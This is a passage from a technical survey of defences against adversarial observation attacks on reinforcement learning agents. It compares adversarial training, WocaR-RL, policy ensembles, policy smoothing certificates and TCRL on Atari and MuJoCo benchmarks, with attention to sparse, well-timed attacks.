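| Space Invaders | 2,836 / 63 | 2,719 / 2,558 | 2,408 / 1,975 | 2,395 / 2,000 |
| Carnival | 4,387 / 542 | 4,586 / 4,506 | 3,918 / 3,743 | 3,781 / 3,575 |

Training on every step gave the best score under attack in all three games, though the agent learned more slowly than with ordinary training. With no attack, it lowered the score by 4% in Space Invaders and raised it by about 5% in Carnival.

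These results don't show that training on intermittent perturbations is a poor defence in general. In Wang's version, the game followed the actions the agent chose from unperturbed observations, even when the training data included perturbed ones. The agent therefore got little practice recovering from the wrong moves that perturbations cause. The tests also perturbed every step, which favours agents trained with perturbations at every step.

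### Giving important states more weight

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, which combines two ideas relevant to timed attacks. It estimates how much an attacker could hurt the agent in the long run, and it puts the most weight on keeping the agent's actions stable in states where a mistake would do the most harm.

For the long-run estimate, they train a second network to predict the return under the worst attack:

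Q_worst(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in I(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ],

where I(s′) is the set of inducible actions in the next state. This is the exact recursion described earlier, with an unlimited number of strikes. To find the inducible actions, they calculate bounds on the agent's outputs when its input changes by up to the permitted amount. These bounds can include actions that no perturbation could really cause, which makes the estimate pessimistic. Training then favours actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary ones.

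To keep actions stable, one training method penalises the agent if a permitted perturbation can change its policy a lot. It multiplies the penalty by the value gap, the measure of importance that Torrey and Taylor used for advice. If the gap is 2 when the ball is near the paddle and 0.1 when it is far away, the same change in the policy counts 20 times as much near the paddle.

Like every measure based on ordinary Q-values, the weight is zero at step 0 of Yu and colleagues' tree, where the best attack begins. The worst-case estimate can make up for this. If the attacker can reverse any choice, going right at step 0 has a worst-case value of −8.1 and going left −0.81, so training would favour going left.

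The table shows some of the results for DQN agents. SA-DQN is an earlier defence that also penalises unstable actions but gives every state equal weight. Both attacks change the observation at every step by up to three grey levels. One takes ten gradient steps on each observation, while the other uses reinforcement learning to find perturbations that lower the long-run return.

| Game | Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
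|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

In BankHeist, SA-DQN kept 94% of its score under the gradient attack but only 39% under the learned one, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the agent look safe. WocaR-DQN kept 62% under the learned attack, but it scored 7% lower than ordinary DQN without an attack.

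When Liang and colleagues removed the importance weights for a simulated HalfCheetah robot, the agent became less robust, most clearly under learned attacks. This is some evidence that concentrating protection on important states helps. However, their main tests don't include an attacker who strikes only in those states, the case where the weights should help most. An attacker might also look for moments when a perturbation is harmful despite a small value gap.

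### Choosing a policy after seeing how the attacker behaves

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* that real attackers are often weaker than the worst case, partly because they must first get past strong sensor protections, which can limit when and how strongly they attack. Their defender keeps a small set of policies, each suited to different attackers, instead of one cautious policy.

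Before each episode, the agent picks one of these policies at random, with all of them equally likely at first. After the episode, it uses the total reward to raise the probability of policies that have done well. It doesn't need to detect whether an attack occurred.

They tested sets of five policies on MuJoCo robots, using a continuous-control version of the learned attack that had done so much damage in BankHeist. The table compares the sets' average returns with those of WocaR-PPO, the version of WocaR-RL for such robots.

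| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | Five policies, no attack | WocaR-PPO, learned attack | Five policies, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Under attack, the gains were large for Walker2d and Ant, but for Hopper and HalfCheetah they were smaller than the variation between episodes. Training took about twice as long as it did for WocaR-PPO.

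The agent also needs many episodes to find the right policy. Liu and colleagues use a known bound on how far its average return can fall below that of the best single policy in the set. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the expected shortfall after T episodes is at most 2H√(K log K / T), where K is the number of policies. With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments the agent did better than that and found the best policy within 800 episodes. But an attacker who can crash a car with one strike could do so before the agent has found that policy.

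Maximizing average return is also a problem if attacks are rare but serious. Suppose one policy earns 100 normally and 0 under attack, while another always earns 80. If the attacker strikes in one episode out of 100, the first policy averages 99, so the agent will learn to prefer it. That is sensible when the agent only loses some points in a game, but not when the attack injures someone.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that switched on and off, either periodically or at random, while the Ant robot was adapting. Their agent's average reward stayed above that of the other defences. They don't explicitly say whether the attack could switch within an episode. Because the agent chooses a policy only at the start of an episode, the switching probably happened between episodes, with the attacker perturbing every step while active. If so, they tested rare attacks but not attacks that perturb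 only a few steps.

### A guarantee for the whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a limit on the damage any attacker can do, however the attacker chooses the steps. The agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation before acting on it. If a perturbation is small compared with the noise, the noisy observations look much the same with or without it, so the agent's behaviour can't change too much.

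The defender first runs many episodes with noise but no attack, and measures the probability p that the return reaches some chosen level. Under any attack of total size B, that probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the agent reaches the chosen level in 95% of noisy episodes. An attack as large as the noise level (B = σ) can reduce this to 74% at worst, and one twice as large can reduce it to 36%. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it usually makes the task harder and so lowers p.

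The proof is harder than for a single image because the attacker can adapt later perturbations to the noise at earlier steps, for example by exploiting a mistake the noise caused. Kumar and colleagues show that in the worst case, adapting doesn't help the attacker. The most damaging attack in their proof uses its whole perturbation budget at the first step.

The guarantee therefore fully covers sparse attacks, but it doesn't improve when the attacker is limited to a few strikes, because the same formula applies to one strike or a thousand if B is the same.

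### What the total budget allows

Kumar and colleagues measure the total size of an attack as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If this total is limited to B, an attacker who makes k equal strikes can give each one a size of B/√k. With B = 1, the attacker can make one strike of size 1, 25 strikes of size 0.2 or 2,500 strikes of size 0.02. The sizes of many small strikes can therefore add up to much more than B.

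This budget differs from a cap on the number of strikes or on the change to each pixel. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.01 has a Euclidean size of 0.01 × √7,056 = 0.84. Turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1. The two changes have similar Euclidean sizes, although the first is nearly invisible and the second is easy to see.

The table converts some of the attacks described earlier. The sizes are upper limits because a pixel that is already almost black or white can't always change by the full amount.

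| Attack | Size of each strike | Strikes per game | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of Pong, 0.01 per pixel in the newest frame | 0.84 | 2,499 | 42 |
| Yu and colleagues' learned attacker in Pong | 0.84 | About 97 | 8.3 |
| Qu and colleagues' one-pixel attack in Breakout | 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Kos and Song's value-based attack in Pong | 0.042 | About 120 | 0.46 |

Yu and colleagues' attacker perturbed about 26 times fewer steps than an attack on every step, but its total perturbation size was only five times smaller. To cover this sparser attack, a certificate would have to remain useful at a total perturbation size of 8.3. Kos and Song's attack perturbs more steps, but a certificate would only have to cover a much smaller total size, because each perturbation is tiny and the frames are smaller.

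### Where the guarantee was useful

Kumar and colleagues tested their defence on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, and on CartPole and Mountain Car. Their Pong game ended after one point, which typically took about 100 steps. They ran 10,000 episodes of each task to calculate the guarantees.

They also designed an attack to fit the total budget. Against the DQN agents, it perturbs an observation only if it can induce an action with a much lower Q-value than the agent's best action. This saves the budget for steps that look important, and unlike the preference rule, the attack checks which action the perturbation causes. In Pong and CartPole, undefended agents under this attack scored below the minimum guaranteed for defended agents under any attack of the same size.

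The defended agents did much better under attack than the guarantee required. Kumar and colleagues don't know whether the guarantee is too pessimistic or their attack was too weak. The noise makes the defended agents hard to attack, and a better attacker might do more damage.

The guarantee also covers altered frames that stay in the agent's input for several steps. Each change counts toward the attacker's perturbation limit once, when the frame first appears.

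The certificates became much weaker for a full game of Pong. One reason may be that the formula has to hold for every possible task, including one in which the first observation determines the whole outcome. In a full game, a single strike can usually make the agent lose only one point out of 21, but the proof doesn't use this fact.

Longer games also give the attacker more chances. If the attacker has a budget of B = σ for each of 21 points, the total budget for the game is √21σ, or about 4.6σ. For an agent that reaches its target score in 95% of games without an attack, the guaranteed share then falls to about 0.2%.

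*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates the guarantee by searching directly for the lowest possible average return, whereas Kumar and colleagues first bound the probability of reaching each level of return.

### Certifying single actions

Another approach is to prove that no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action in a given state. CROP (Wu et al., 2022) uses smoothing to certify both individual actions and the return.

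If the defender can certify every action in an episode, an attacker who stays within the size limit cannot change the agent's behavior, however many time steps are perturbed. But Kumar and colleagues point out that if even one of these certificates fails, the rest give little information about the return. In Pong, the agent can safely change its action while the ball is far away. A method that needs every action to stay the same counts this as a failure, while a certificate for the return allows it.

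Certificates for actions are still useful for finding weak points. Suppose a developer certifies the actions at 95 of the 100 steps in a recorded episode. The attacker's first successful strike must come at one of the other five. But after that, the agent may enter states that weren't in the recording, where the certificates don't apply. Liang and colleagues make a similar criticism of several earlier methods that certify actions, because an action that is safe now can lead to a state where the next attack does great damage.

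### Training for perturbations that build up

A 2026 defence prepares agents for attacks that change gradually. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. They assume that an attacker can't change the perturbation δ_t too abruptly:

‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖ ≤ c_t, where c_t = c_{t−1} + α‖δ_{t−1}‖.

The bound c_t grows after each perturbation, at a rate set by α. If α is 0.5 and the bound starts at 0.01, the first perturbation can be at most 0.01, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0525. The bound stays at 0.01 until the first strike, so an attacker can't make that strike larger by waiting. The model therefore allows a small isolated strike but excludes a sudden large one. A single strike in TORCS of the kind Sun and colleagues used, with no limit on its size, would fall outside the model.

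TCRL estimates the highest safety cost an attacker could cause and trains the agent to keep it below the limit. It also tries to make the agent's rewards harder to predict, so an attacker can learn less from past rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on four tasks with simulated balls and cars. In one task, a ball must move fast without crossing safety boundaries. Under the gradual attack, the average safety cost was 1.6 with TCRL, 29.3 with training against an attack designed to raise the cost, and 241.5 with no robust training.

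However, when the attacker could change the perturbation freely from one step to the next, agents trained against the attack designed to raise the cost had lower costs under that attack than TCRL agents in all four tasks (4.6 against 6.6 in the ball task). This advantage is expected given their training, but it suggests that protection against gradual attacks doesn't fully carry over to other attacks.

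The gradual attack was also far from the worst one for reward. In the ball task, the TCRL agent earned more reward under attack (1,155) than without it (1,032). Xu and colleagues call the attack worst-case, but it tries to raise the safety cost as well as lower the reward, which may explain the increase.

### Which defences have faced a timed attack?

The table shows the perturbations used in each experiment. Only two of the defences were tested against an attacker that chose a limited number of time steps or saved a perturbation budget for them. One of the two is WALL, which trains a team of agents against the Wolfpack attack.

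| Defence | Training | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Perturbations at random steps | Every step |
| Kos and Song | Perturbations at every step | Every step |
| Wang | Perturbations at every step | Every step |
| WocaR-RL (Liang and colleagues) | Estimated worst attack on every step | Every step |
| Set of policies (Liu and colleagues) | Learned attackers | Every step, and attacks that switch on and off |
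| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Random noise at every step | Timed by Q-value, with a total budget |
| WALL (Lee and colleagues) | Timed four-step attacks on actions | Timed four-step attacks on actions, and others |
| TCRL (Xu and colleagues) | Estimated worst safety cost | Every step, gradual or sudden |

WALL's results are encouraging, but the attacker replaced the agents' actions directly. The results therefore show that a team can learn to recover from well-timed mistakes, but not that its members can resist perturbed observations. Of these defences, only policy smoothing was tested against a timed attack on observations, and that attack used a simple rule based on Q-values.

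A stronger test would be to train a new attacker against each defended agent. An attacker that learned when to strike an ordinary agent may choose poor moments against one that has learned to stay away from danger. Yu and colleagues' method would work for this, with a range of penalties per strike. The limit on perturbation size at each step should be the same in every test, to show how much return the agent loses to one strike, to five, and to an unlimited number.

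Forcing wrong actions directly, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would also show whether the training has taught the agent to recover or only made its actions harder to change. In the second case, a larger perturbation, or one the training didn't cover, could still crash the agent when applied at a single time step.
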